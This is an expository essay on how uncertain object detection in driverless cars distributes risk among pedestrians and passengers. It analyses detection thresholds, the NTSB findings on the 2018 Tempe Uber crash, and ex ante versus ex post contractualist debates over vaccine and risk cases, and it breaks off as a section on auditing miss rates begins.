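# Fair distribution of risk when machine perception is uncertain

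## How uncertain perception puts people at risk

A driverless vehicle uses sensors to locate the people around it, but the results are never quite certain. Its software gives each possible person a confidence score, acts on the high-scoring detections and discards the rest. It therefore sometimes ignores a real person and sometimes reacts to one who isn't there. Both errors do harm, and the harm can fall unevenly. Someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road may be harder to detect than an adult on a marked crossing at noon, and so may face more risk from the same car. Distributing risk fairly under uncertain perception means deciding how much danger such errors may place on one person for the sake of other people's safety, time or money. The problem arises for any machine that moves among people or flags them. Road vehicles have the richest evidence and literature, and face recognition offers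 a useful contrast.

### From sensor data to braking

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb at night, about forty metres ahead of a car. The car's cameras record images, while its lidar and radar measure distances with laser pulses and radio waves respectively. A detector, typically a trained neural network, searches these data for objects. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) describes the detector's output as a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" or "bus" and a *confidence score* between 0 and 1. Detectors propose many more boxes than there are objects, so engineers set a *detection threshold*. The software treats boxes that score above the threshold as real objects and drops the rest.

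Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which documents a current open-source driving system, gives a threshold of 0.35 for the standard lidar detector and 0.2 for one of the camera detectors. The lidar detector therefore drops a pedestrian it scores at 0.34 from its list of detections, though a score of 0.36 would keep them in.

Such thresholds are often set by trial and error. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested a range of them on ten twenty-second driving recordings. They chose the value that brought a route planner, using the detector's output, closest to the route it would have planned with perfect knowledge. The best value was 0.55 for one detector and 0.15 or 0.25 for another, depending on how they averaged, so an object that scores 0.4 can be discarded in one system and kept in another. In one scene, the stricter detector found a bus but scored it below 0.55,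 so the bus was discarded. The researchers then exempted from the threshold any object close to the car or on course to hit it, which restored the bus and improved the planned route. Across all the recordings, however, the exemption made planning somewhat worse, because it also let in many nonexistent objects, which the planner steered around.

Boxes that pass the threshold go to a tracker, which matches them across frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. Tracking can correct some errors, since Autoware's tracker can keep following an object that one detector has lost. It can also filter out more objects. By default, according to Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, the software does not pass on "tentative" objects, those with lower confidence. The next stage predicts where each tracked object will go, which Autoware does using the lanes on a stored map. A planner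 compares the predicted paths with the car's own and then brakes, steers or carries on. Autoware's planner also receives the raw lidar points from above the ground, so it may still treat a pedestrian the detector misses as an unidentified obstacle.

Not every vehicle works in such separate steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the company trains end to end, meaning that corrections pass back through all its parts together. The model still produces explicit objects and trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's vice president of onboard software warns of competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems. Such a system may have no threshold that an outsider could read or adjust, but it can still fail to detect people.

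### Misses, false alarms and calibration

A *miss* is a person who is present but whom the system does not detect, and the *miss rate* is the share of people present, overall or within a group, who go undetected. A *false alarm* is a wrong detection, such as a pedestrian reported where there is only a signpost. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, sometimes sharply. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the threshold of a widely used camera detector on clear-day images so that it missed no more than 20% of objects of all kinds. At night, the same threshold missed between 28% and 36%. Lowering it enough to return to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. These figures are for single images, before a tracker has removed detections that appear only briefly, so a whole vehicle should do better. They still show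 that a threshold that seems safe on a clear day can be inadequate at night.

The two errors also differ in how visible they are. A false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown, which passengers feel and engineers can find in the log. As Taylor and colleagues remark, a miss leaves no trace while the car is running, because the system produces the same output for an undetected pedestrian as for an empty road. A company that tunes its cars based on passenger complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms.

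A detector's scores are *calibrated* when they match frequencies, so that 70% of the reports scored 0.7 are correct. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, according to earlier research cited in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), and common evaluations fix the threshold at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5. Calibration helps, but it does not remove the trade-off, because, as the same paper notes, it does not guarantee any particular miss rate. For example, if a perfectly calibrated detector gives a thousand candidates a score of 0.2, two hundred of them are real people, and a threshold of 0.5 discards all two hundred. Calibration also cannot help a person whom the detector never proposes as a candidate, because that person has no score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) identifies this gap as specific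 to object detection.

Safety engineers define *risk* as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose a car's perception system reports a person standing at the roadside with a calibrated score of 0.3, meaning that 30% of such reports are correct. If a person standing there would step into the road one time in ten, the chance that someone steps out is 3%. A car that slows for every such report will slow unnecessarily about 97 times in 100, while a car that never slows will meet a person at full speed about three times in 100. Whether the 97 small delays outweigh those three encounters depends on how severe each harm is and on who suffers it.

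| Error | What the vehicle does | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | Keeps its speed and course, or brakes too late | The undetected person outside, who may die |
| False alarm, sudden | Brakes hard or swerves for nothing | Passengers, the driver behind, a cyclist alongside |
| False alarm, repeated | Slows or stops again and again | Passengers and other traffic, mostly through delay |

When an autonomous vehicle fails to detect someone, the severe harm falls on that one person, who often gains nothing from the trip. False alarms usually spread smaller harms over more people, but Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020) point out in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* that mistaking something else for a bicycle can endanger people around the car, as can failing to recognise a real one. In face recognition, a false alarm harms the person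 whom the system wrongly matches to somebody on a watchlist.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

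| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
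| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, and the software kept tracking something until the crash, so the system did not miss her in the narrow sense. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would cross until she was almost in front of the car.

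Several design rules produced that result. The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new, stationary object. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and assumed they were standing still. It generally gave vehicles and bicycles the goal of travelling along their lane, which did not fit someone wheeling a bicycle across the road. Even a correct label would have helped only partly, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured velocity, and only if the label "pedestrian" stayed the same. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the failure to classify her and predict her path to a design that did not allow for jaywalking.

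The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the collision now required harder braking than the design's limit of about seven-tenths of the acceleration of gravity. This triggered what Uber called action suppression, in which the car held back its braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. After the second ended, the design permitted maximum braking only if that would prevent the crash entirely. It would not, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually. It was travelling at 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, two hundredths of a second before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the permitted maximum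 from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph, if the brakes had taken full effect immediately. In practice, braking force takes time to build, and Uber's limit on sudden changes in braking would have added to the delay.

The worry about false alarms was reasonable. In the eighteen months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, so the figures cannot measure the danger. But they make it plausible that people in or behind the car stood to benefit from the one-second suppression of braking, while the person in the road bore the consequences.

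Uber knew that its cars would encounter jaywalkers, but its software did not provide for them. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and the company trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, added crossing mid-block to a pedestrian's possible goals, and removed action suppression. When the company replayed the sensor data from the crash through the revised software, it classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This result comes from the company's own simulation, and the revised software contained other changes too. If the result is even roughly right, the sensors had gathered enough evidence to save her, but the original software's rules for interpreting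 that evidence kept it from using the evidence in time.

The software was one cause among several. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, which was streaming a television show. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's thin oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. But the software's design determined in advance which pedestrians would depend most on the operator's attention. The software predicted that people on a crosswalk would cross, so the operator was their second line of defence, while for people crossing elsewhere the operator was much closer to being the only one.

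Borenstein and colleagues accept that everyone on the road has some responsibility for safety, but they reject shifting the main burden from manufacturers to pedestrians and cyclists, for instance by requiring cyclists to carry beacons that cars can detect. They quote the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who advised people around driverless cars to "please be lawful and please be considerate", and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who objected that the promise of eliminating traffic deaths now depended on everybody else changing their behaviour. The Tempe design implicitly shifted the burden to pedestrians, because its rule about predicted paths, which looks like a technical detail, determined whose mistakes the car would allow for.

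### From dilemmas to risk

Public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has often started with the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the version for cars, a vehicle must either hit a child or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. The Tempe crash involved no such choice. The thought experiment has only two options, with the scene fully known and the outcomes certain, whereas a real car has many options and only probabilities about who is there, what they will do and how badly a collision would hurt them.

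Risk management fits these conditions better. For each possible manoeuvre, the designer multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results, then compares the totals. The method covers ordinary driving as well as emergencies, including choices such as how much room to leave a pedestrian, how closely to follow and where to sit in the lane. No single choice feels like a moral decision, but software repeats it over millions of miles, and a slight imbalance of risk causes injuries. Investigators can inspect the calculation after a crash, and engineers can adjust it. The method also always yields an action, while fixed rules may conflict, or may make a car pursue a 1% chance of keeping a rule when braking would have made the crash less severe.

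Minimizing total expected harm doesn't account for who bears that harm. A car between a truck and a small car may lower the total by moving away from the truck, where a crash would be worse, and towards the small car. Repeated often enough, this shifts crashes from truck drivers to people in small cars, none of whom agreed to it. A detection threshold can likewise shift risk onto people whom the sensors detect poorly, even when it gives the lowest total expected harm.

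Calling such an arrangement unfair requires a standard, and the possible standards differ in when the judgement is made. An *ex ante* judgement considers each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. An *ex post* judgement considers how people end up, including the person who ends up worst off. When Herzberg set out that evening, her prospects may have been about as good as anyone's, or they may already have been worse because of where she was going to cross. She was killed. When perception cannot be made perfect, whom may a designer leave at greater risk, by how much, and on what grounds that those people could accept?

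## Choosing a standard: people's prospects or their outcomes

Contractualism is a moral theory that puts who bears a harm before how large the total harm is. In the version that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is right if the agent could justify it to every person it affects. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and the agent compares these *complaints* individually, without adding them together. The right option is the one against which the strongest complaint is weakest. In one of Scanlon's examples, a worker called Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The complaints of millions of annoyed viewers don't outweigh Jones's, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

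The theory should appeal to anyone who suspects that a detection threshold trades a few pedestrians' safety for many passengers' convenience. But Jones is certainly being hurt, whereas a pedestrian whom a car might fail to detect faces only a risk until the car arrives. Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint a risk can support, and much of their debate is about a hypothetical vaccination programme.

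### Three vaccines

Johann Frick devised the Mass Vaccination case for a 2015 article. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) restates it with three options. A virus will kill a million children unless someone produces a vaccine, and it is possible to produce only one.

| Vaccine | What happens to the children |
|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | All survive, each with one leg permanently paralysed |
| Vaccine 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others |
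| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 survive unharmed and 1,000 die; their genes show in advance which 1,000 |

Vaccines 2 and 3 each lead to about a thousand deaths. Frick calls the children who die under Vaccine 2 "luckless" and those who die under Vaccine 3 "doomed".

Frick is an ex ante contractualist, so he measures each child's complaint by that child's prospects before anyone receives the vaccine. Under Vaccine 2, a child's complaint is only 0.1% as strong as a complaint against certain death, so it is weaker than a complaint against certain paralysis. Under Vaccine 3, a thousand children can complain of certain death. Frick therefore prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3.

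An ex post contractualist looks at how the children end up. The probability that Vaccine 2 works for every child is 0.999 to the power of one million, which is effectively zero. Some child will die, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. The ex post contractualist therefore prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccines 2 and 3, and is probably indifferent between those two.

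### The case for judging by prospects

Frick's main argument starts by supposing that one child, Ann, is the only patient and that the doctor cares only about her interests. Rüger puts full health at 10, death at 0 and life with a paralysed leg at 8. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to Ann, while Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99, so the doctor should choose Vaccine 2. The other 999,999 children face the same prospects, so Vaccine 2 is the better choice for each of them as well. Whatever happens, a doctor who chooses Vaccine 2 can tell every child that the decision was in that child's interest as far as anyone knew, which a doctor who chooses Vaccine 1 cannot do.

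This argument relies on *ex ante Pareto*, which requires choosing an option if it has higher expected value for every person than any alternative. The conclusion doesn't depend much on valuing life with paralysis at 8, since Vaccine 2 has higher expected value even if paralysis makes life only slightly worse. But at a value of 8, Vaccine 2 remains better for Ann at any risk of death below 20%, and if a million people in her position each faced a 19% risk, the expected number of deaths would be 190,000. Anyone who objects to choosing Vaccine 2 in that case must doubt that risks of death trade against disability at a constant rate, or think that the number of deaths matters in itself.

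In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) imagines a risky treatment that is right for one patient, then adds more patients one at a time. If a second patient is in the same position and there is enough medicine for both, adding that patient creates no conflict, and neither does adding a third. Yet on the ex post view, the treatment becomes wrong once the group is so large that a death is nearly certain.

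Steuwer also describes a case in which the answer depends on who decides. A pollutant in the groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger. A chemical can prevent this, but it has a one in forty million chance of killing any given person. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance of even one death is just over 1%, which an ex post contractualist might accept, there and in other counties of that size. Across the whole state, with forty million residents, the chance of at least one death is about 63%, so the state government might have to refuse a chemical that every county may permit, though nobody's risk has changed. A regulator deciding whether to approve driverless cars city by city or nationally would face the same problem.

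The ex post view may also forbid too much. Air travel, large construction projects and higher speed limits all foreseeably kill people, and those who die have a stronger complaint than those who would only be inconvenienced without these activities. By that reasoning, no detection threshold could make a fleet of driverless cars acceptable, and human driving would be forbidden too. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, mentions the partial answer that such activities also save lives, so forbidding them would also lead to deaths.

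Suikkanen recounts a further objection from Frick. Clara, a child who faces the choice alone, takes Vaccine 2 and dies. Frick thinks she has no complaint, because the gamble was in her interest. He asks why a child who dies in the mass programme should have one, when the only difference is that other children were at risk too. He suspects that the ex post view adds up complaints after all, across possible worlds instead of across people.

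A defender of the ex post view can reply that Clara does have a complaint once the gamble has killed her. When Clara alone was at risk, her death was a remote possibility, but with a million children the doctor knows that someone will die who would have lived with Vaccine 1. On this reply, the larger number removes the doctor's excuse of not having foreseen a death, though it doesn't make any one death worse. The reply will persuade only someone who already finds Clara's complaint plausible, and many people will feel, with Frick, that she took a good bet and lost.

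### Victims whom nobody can name

Rüger calls the single-person argument "very seductive" but thinks contractualists should reject it. He changes Vaccine 3 so that it still cannot work for exactly 1,000 children because of their genes, but nobody knows which children they are. The doctors tested all million children and counted the positive results, but then lost the names in a computer failure. Each child's prospects are now the same as under Vaccine 2, worth 9.99, so Frick must permit this vaccine while forbidding the original Vaccine 3. Rüger sees no relevant difference between the two, because in both cases the vaccine was never going to work for those 1,000 children.

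To support this, he imagines a second vaccine of the same kind, which will fail a different thousand children, also unknown. There is no reason to prefer either vaccine, so the doctors pick one at random. Just before they administer it, they recover the names of the children it will fail. Rüger thinks it would be wrong to switch, since that would favour one thousand children over another for no reason. Learning the names therefore shouldn't change how anyone judges the vaccine.

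In his next case, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose between letting him shoot at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, and letting him shoot at the heavy ones, which will crack and leave 25 people permanently disfigured. Their lives will then be worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists of both kinds agree that you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, anyone could be in the ordinary one. The expected value of each hostage's life is then 25/26 × 10, or 9.62, if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or 9.52, if he shoots at the heavy ones. Letting him shoot at the ordinary box is better for everyone ex ante, so Frick's view requires letting someone die to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury.

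The result also depends on how many people are in the heavy boxes. On Rüger's figures, the two options tie at 20. With 19 people there, you should save the person behind ordinary glass, and with 21 you should let that person die, although nobody's possible injury is any worse. Rüger thinks this dependence on numbers is the kind of aggregation that contractualism was meant to prevent. Frick accepts the dependence and calls it "counting the numbers without aggregating".

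Suikkanen describes an older case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that has the same structure. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. You could find and remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the labourer's injury. Each labourer has a 1% chance of being the victim, so each one's ex ante complaint is only a tenth as strong as yours. By the ex ante standard you may leave the mine where it is, though most people would think you ought to remove it.

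Frick offers a partial defence. In a case much like Rüger's, an expensive test could identify the doomed children. Frick argues that doctors may go ahead without the test, given "justifiable limits on the resources" they should spend on information about each child. The doctors' ignorance therefore excuses them only when finding out would cost too much.

The ex ante view also strongly favours people whose danger is already known. Suppose a mine can spend its money either on rescuing one trapped miner or on reducing the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred others. The trapped miner faces near-certain death, so his complaint is the strongest and Frick's view favours the rescue, although prevention would save two lives on average. An ex post contractualist seems bound to prefer prevention, but Rüger points out that the outcome is quite uncertain, since the chance that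 at least two miners would die is only about 60%. With a million miners instead of a hundred, prevention would save 20,000 lives on average, and the ex ante view would still favour the rescue. Frick concedes that contractualism must be supplemented with other moral principles in such cases. Rüger finds this ad hoc, and adds that concern for total welfare would not help with the glass boxes, where it supports the same choice as Frick's view.

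### Deciding as if fully informed

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) give a different argument against ex ante Pareto, one that doesn't require contractualism. In their example, Adam and Bill, both aged ten, will soon go blind. A stranger called Teresa can make one of two medicines, and must give the same one to both boys. The equal medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment. The unequal medicine leaves one boy with excellent sight and the other with a severe impairment, and each boy has a 50% chance of being the one with excellent sight. The table shows how good each result would be for each boy, where 1 is full sight.

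| Medicine | Boy | If Adam is the lucky one | If Bill is the lucky one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unequal | Adam | 1 | 0.65 |
| | Bill | 0.65 | 1 |

The unequal medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each boy, against 0.8 for the equal medicine, so ex ante Pareto favours the unequal one. But Teresa cares about equality. If she knew Adam would be the lucky one, she would choose the equal medicine, because she thinks raising Bill from 0.65 to 0.8 matters more than keeping Adam at 1. If she knew Bill would be lucky, she would choose the equal medicine for Adam's sake. She therefore already knows that with full information she would choose the equal medicine, whichever boy is lucky, and it would be irrational to choose anything else now.

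Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call this the *principle of full information*. It holds that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way now. They extend it to cases where you would prefer one option in some states and be indifferent in the others. They argue that the appeal to each boy's prospects fails because it relies on what a poorly informed guardian would want, when Teresa knows that fully informed guardians would disagree with each other.

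The argument fails when only one person is affected or when everyone will share the same fate. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would prefer the gamble in one state and the safe medicine in the other, so she couldn't tell in advance what full information would lead her to choose. The argument also depends on her view that the worse-off boy's gain of 0.15 outweighs the other's loss of 0.2. Someone who just adds up well-being would choose the unequal medicine in both states.

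In Mass Vaccination, the phrase "every possible state" doesn't strictly cover Vaccine 2, because in one extremely unlikely outcome all million children survive unharmed and Vaccine 2 was the better choice. The phrase does cover Rüger's variant, in which exactly a thousand children die whatever happens, at least for someone who would choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3 when the victims are known. It would be odd if the remote possibility that every child survives unharmed made a moral difference. Steuwer makes a similar point about a coin toss that harms one of two people unless the coin lands on its edge. But a rule that also covers nearly certain harm has to take probabilities into account, which makes it less simple than choosing what one would choose in every state.

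Equal chances may also matter in themselves. Some philosophers value a fair lottery only because it prevents favouritism. On that view, Teresa should ignore the boys' equal chances, since nobody doubts her impartiality. Others think the worse result is less unfair to someone who had a real chance of the better one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't choose between these views, but they accept that the unequal medicine might be better if the second is right.

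Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve take a real example from breast cancer screening. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because for each woman the expected harms of testing modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that a doctor acting for a patient shouldn't recommend a test that is expected to do her more harm than good. But task force members are also public officials, responsible for how health is distributed. If moving money from other services could make screening less burdensome, for instance by reducing false alarms, they might have reason to do so to prevent many early deaths, even if every woman's overall prospects became slightly worse.

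### Positions in between

In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), the economist Marc Fleurbaey had already worked out a formal compromise. He objects to applying equality only to people's prospects. Suppose climate change will either help the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. If everyone has an even chance of gaining or losing, their expected well-being may be no lower than before. A rule based only on prospects would then count the change as harmless, even though either result would be much worse overall than no change.

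His alternative first finds, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. It then averages those levels, weighted by the probability of each outcome. One possible formula for the first step is the harmonic mean, which gives low values extra weight. For Teresa's unequal medicine, the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.65 is about 0.79 in both states, so the equal medicine is better, at 0.8. If the boys were certain to share the same fate, the two states would have levels of 1 and 0.65, which average 0.825, and the gamble would be better. The rule therefore works like an ex post rule when the final distribution is known, and like an ex ante rule when risk creates no inequality.

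The result depends on how heavily the chosen formula penalizes inequality. A milder formula, which averages the square roots and then squares the result, gives Teresa's unequal medicine a value of about 0.82, so she should choose it. Fleurbaey also acknowledges that the rule makes it hard to evaluate one part of the population separately. Someone using it to assess pedestrians' risk might need to know how well off everyone else was.

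Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but adds that people can also complain about having been put at risk. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can object to the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and to both the risk and his death if it does. In Mass Vaccination, a child under Vaccine 1 can complain of a paralysed leg and of having been certain to suffer it. A child who dies under Vaccine 2 can complain of death and of having faced a 0.1% risk of it. If complaints about risk weigh enough, the first child's combined complaint is stronger, and Vaccine 2 is permissible.

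For Vaccine 2 to be the better choice, a rough calculation suggests that a risk would have to weigh about four times as much as an actual loss equal to its expected size, which seems a lot. On Rüger's scale, paralysis is a loss of 2 points and death a loss of 10, so the luckless child's harm is worse by 8. The expected losses are 2 points for paralysis and 0.01 for the small risk of death, so the other child's risk is worse by only 1.99. Suikkanen doesn't give a figure, and argues that some version of the theory will match whatever moral convictions a person starts with. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but a designer therefore can't use it to discover how much risk is acceptable.

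Steuwer remains on the ex ante side but changes which risks count. In one of his cases, the only ways to avert a catastrophe are to release a hazard that will destroy the leg of Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, or to release dust over California that will kill one of its forty million people. The dust will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that is. On Frick's view, each Californian can complain only of a one-in-forty-million risk of death. Bob's complaint about the certain loss of a leg is stronger, so the dust should be released. Steuwer replies that "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" already refers to one particular person, who faces certain death. That person's complaint should not be discounted for improbability, so it outweighs Bob's, and Bob must lose his leg. If a roulette wheel picked the victim instead, no particular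 Californian would be certain to die when the decision was made. Each would really face only a tiny risk, and Steuwer would agree with Frick that Bob should keep his leg.

A risk can lie in the world or reflect only our ignorance. Steuwer argues that someone who had a real chance of escaping has a weaker complaint than someone who never did. He uses a wartime story, which its source could not vouch for, about an air base where only one pilot in four survived. Sending half the planes out with extra bombs and too little fuel to return would have raised the survival rate to one in two, but the base refused. Steuwer thinks the refusal was right, even if none of the pilots knew which planes would be doomed.

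The moral status of a vaccine therefore depends on how its side effects arise. Victims are luckless if a side effect comes from a random mutation and doomed if it comes from a genetic predisposition. One objection is that physics may determine everything in advance, which would make every victim doomed. Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level of description. At the level of people and objects rather than particles, nothing in a person's past determines that they will die in a traffic accident, whereas an allergy is already a fact about the person it harms.

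Steuwer's view also faces a hard case. If the roulette wheel killed ten people instead of one, each Californian's risk would be only one in four million, so on his view it would still be permissible to let ten people die to save Bob's leg. Steuwer accepts this, but says that at some number of deaths other moral considerations would take priority. He criticizes Frick over *whose* probabilities count, which is harder to settle when engineers disagree about the figures.

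### From vaccines to missed pedestrians

None of these philosophers discusses detectors, and they might not all accept a comparison between the victims in their cases and the people whom a machine fails to detect.

A *random miss* could have happened to anyone exposed, with about equal probability. For example, glare might hide whoever is crossing at that moment, or a passing van might briefly block the sensors. A *systematic miss* recurs for the same people because of a lasting feature, such as small size, an unusual posture or the use of a wheelchair. Random misses resemble Vaccine 2. A systematic miss that the engineers know about resembles Vaccine 3, and one that nobody has discovered resembles Rüger's variant with the lost names.

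The table is based on the assumption that the cars can be run more safely, for example by driving more slowly, and that this would burden each of the other people less than a serious injury would burden the person the cars fail to detect.

| Standard | Random misses | Known systematic misses | Undiscovered systematic misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick's ex ante view | Permits them if the arrangement is a good bet for everyone | Forbids them if the victims' added risk outweighs each other person's cost | Permits them on the same terms as random misses, unless finding out would be reasonably cheap |
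| Ordinary ex post view | Forbids them once a serious injury is nearly certain | Forbids them on the same grounds | Forbids them on the same grounds |
| Suikkanen's view | Depends on the weight given to living under a risk | Harder to permit, because the victims also lived under a greater risk | Depends on whether the risk is an average or that of the affected group |
| Steuwer's view | Permits them if each person's real risk is small enough | Forbids them if the victims' added risk outweighs each other person's cost | Treats them like known ones |

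The vaccine analogy isn't exact. A child whose genes make Vaccine 3 ineffective is certain to die, whereas a wheelchair user whom a detector often misses will usually get home safely. The wheelchair user faces a lasting higher risk, so the strength of their complaint depends on how much higher that risk is.

An invented example shows the difference this makes. A town has a million pedestrians, 10,000 of whom use wheelchairs, and is considering two driving programs. Each would cause an average of ten serious collisions a year with pedestrians the cars fail to detect. Program A spreads the collisions evenly, so everyone has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. Under Program B, five of the ten victims are wheelchair users, so each wheelchair user has a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, fifty times higher than under A. Everyone else has about half the risk they would have under A.

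Someone who minimises total expected harm has no reason to prefer either program. An ex post contractualist has little or no reason to, since about ten people end up badly hurt in both cases. This is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks Program B wrongs wheelchair users. Frick and Steuwer would both choose Program A, even if it caused twelve collisions instead of ten, because the extra risk to each of the other pedestrians would be tiny compared with the reduction for each wheelchair user. That choice is also uncomfortable, because two more people would be hurt every year for the sake of a fairer spread of risk.

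Now suppose the town is using Program B but nobody has recorded which victims used wheelchairs. The town knows only that there are ten collisions a year among a million pedestrians, so as far as it can tell, everyone's risk is 1 in 100,000. On Frick's view, Program B now looks as fair as Program A. Steuwer would say that wheelchair users' risk is still 1 in 2,000, and that their complaint is as strong as it would be if someone had counted. His answer seems better, since the missing data don't make anyone safer. But on his view, designers would have to respond to a complaint they may have no way of knowing about. He allows that people often have some idea of whether a risk is random or built in. With detectors they often should, because if a detector was trained on few examples of wheelchairs, there is obvious reason to suspect that it detects wheelchair users less reliably.

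Frick's view has one safeguard against prolonged ignorance. To prevent his theory from endorsing policies such as a lottery that selects people for forced medical experiments, he requires each step of a policy to be justifiable to every person at the time of that step. Suikkanen and Steuwer both call this the decomposition test. Under this test, a company that runs a fleet of cars can't rely indefinitely on what it knew at launch. Once it learns that its cars fail to detect wheelchair users more often than other people, sending the cars out the next morning is a new decision, which it must be able to justify to wheelchair users even though their prospects are now known to be worse than other people's.

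Ex ante Pareto applies only when everyone's prospects improve. All the children in Mass Vaccination will die without a vaccine, so each one gains from the gamble, but a pedestrian may gain nothing from a car that brakes less often. If driverless cars put every group of pedestrians at less risk than human drivers do, adopting them may improve everyone's prospects. If they are safer for most people but more dangerous for wheelchair users, ex ante Pareto doesn't apply, and someone has to weigh the wheelchair users' complaint against everyone else's. Steuwer thinks that most acceptable large-scale risks have widespread but not universal benefits. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses the separate question of what victims of useful but risky activities should receive afterwards.

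The line between random and systematic misses can also be hard to draw. A trained detector usually gives the same output for the same image, so in one sense it was settled beforehand that it would miss a certain person in a certain light. Steuwer's appeal to levels of description helps, because nothing about that person settled that they would be standing there at that moment. The Tempe crash is harder to classify. The software's failure to predict Elaine Herzberg's path was built in and would have recurred for other people wheeling bicycles across a road away from a crosswalk. But crossing that way is a brief act that most people could do some evening, not a lasting feature of a person. It is close to a lasting feature for someone who crosses there every night because there is no crosswalk near home.

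For a designer, much of the disagreement between Frick and his critics disappears when the facts are cheap to find. Frick excuses ignorance only where further information would cost too much. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa must find out what a medicine will do if she can do so easily, and Steuwer counts the hidden victim's complaint in full either way. Identifying a child's genetic predisposition may be very expensive, but a designer can check whether a detector misses people in wheelchairs by using labelled recordings that include enough wheelchair users.

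## Measuring who is missed

The number of wheelchair users a designer needs to record depends on how small a difference in miss rates the designer wants to find. If a detector misses 20% of other pedestrians and 40% of wheelchair users, recordings of about fifty different wheelchair users will usually reveal the gap. If it misses 25% of wheelchair users, the designer needs about six hundred. Published audits have reached such numbers for some groups but fallen far short for others, and several of their best-known findings look different once you count the people they are based on.

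### How an audit works

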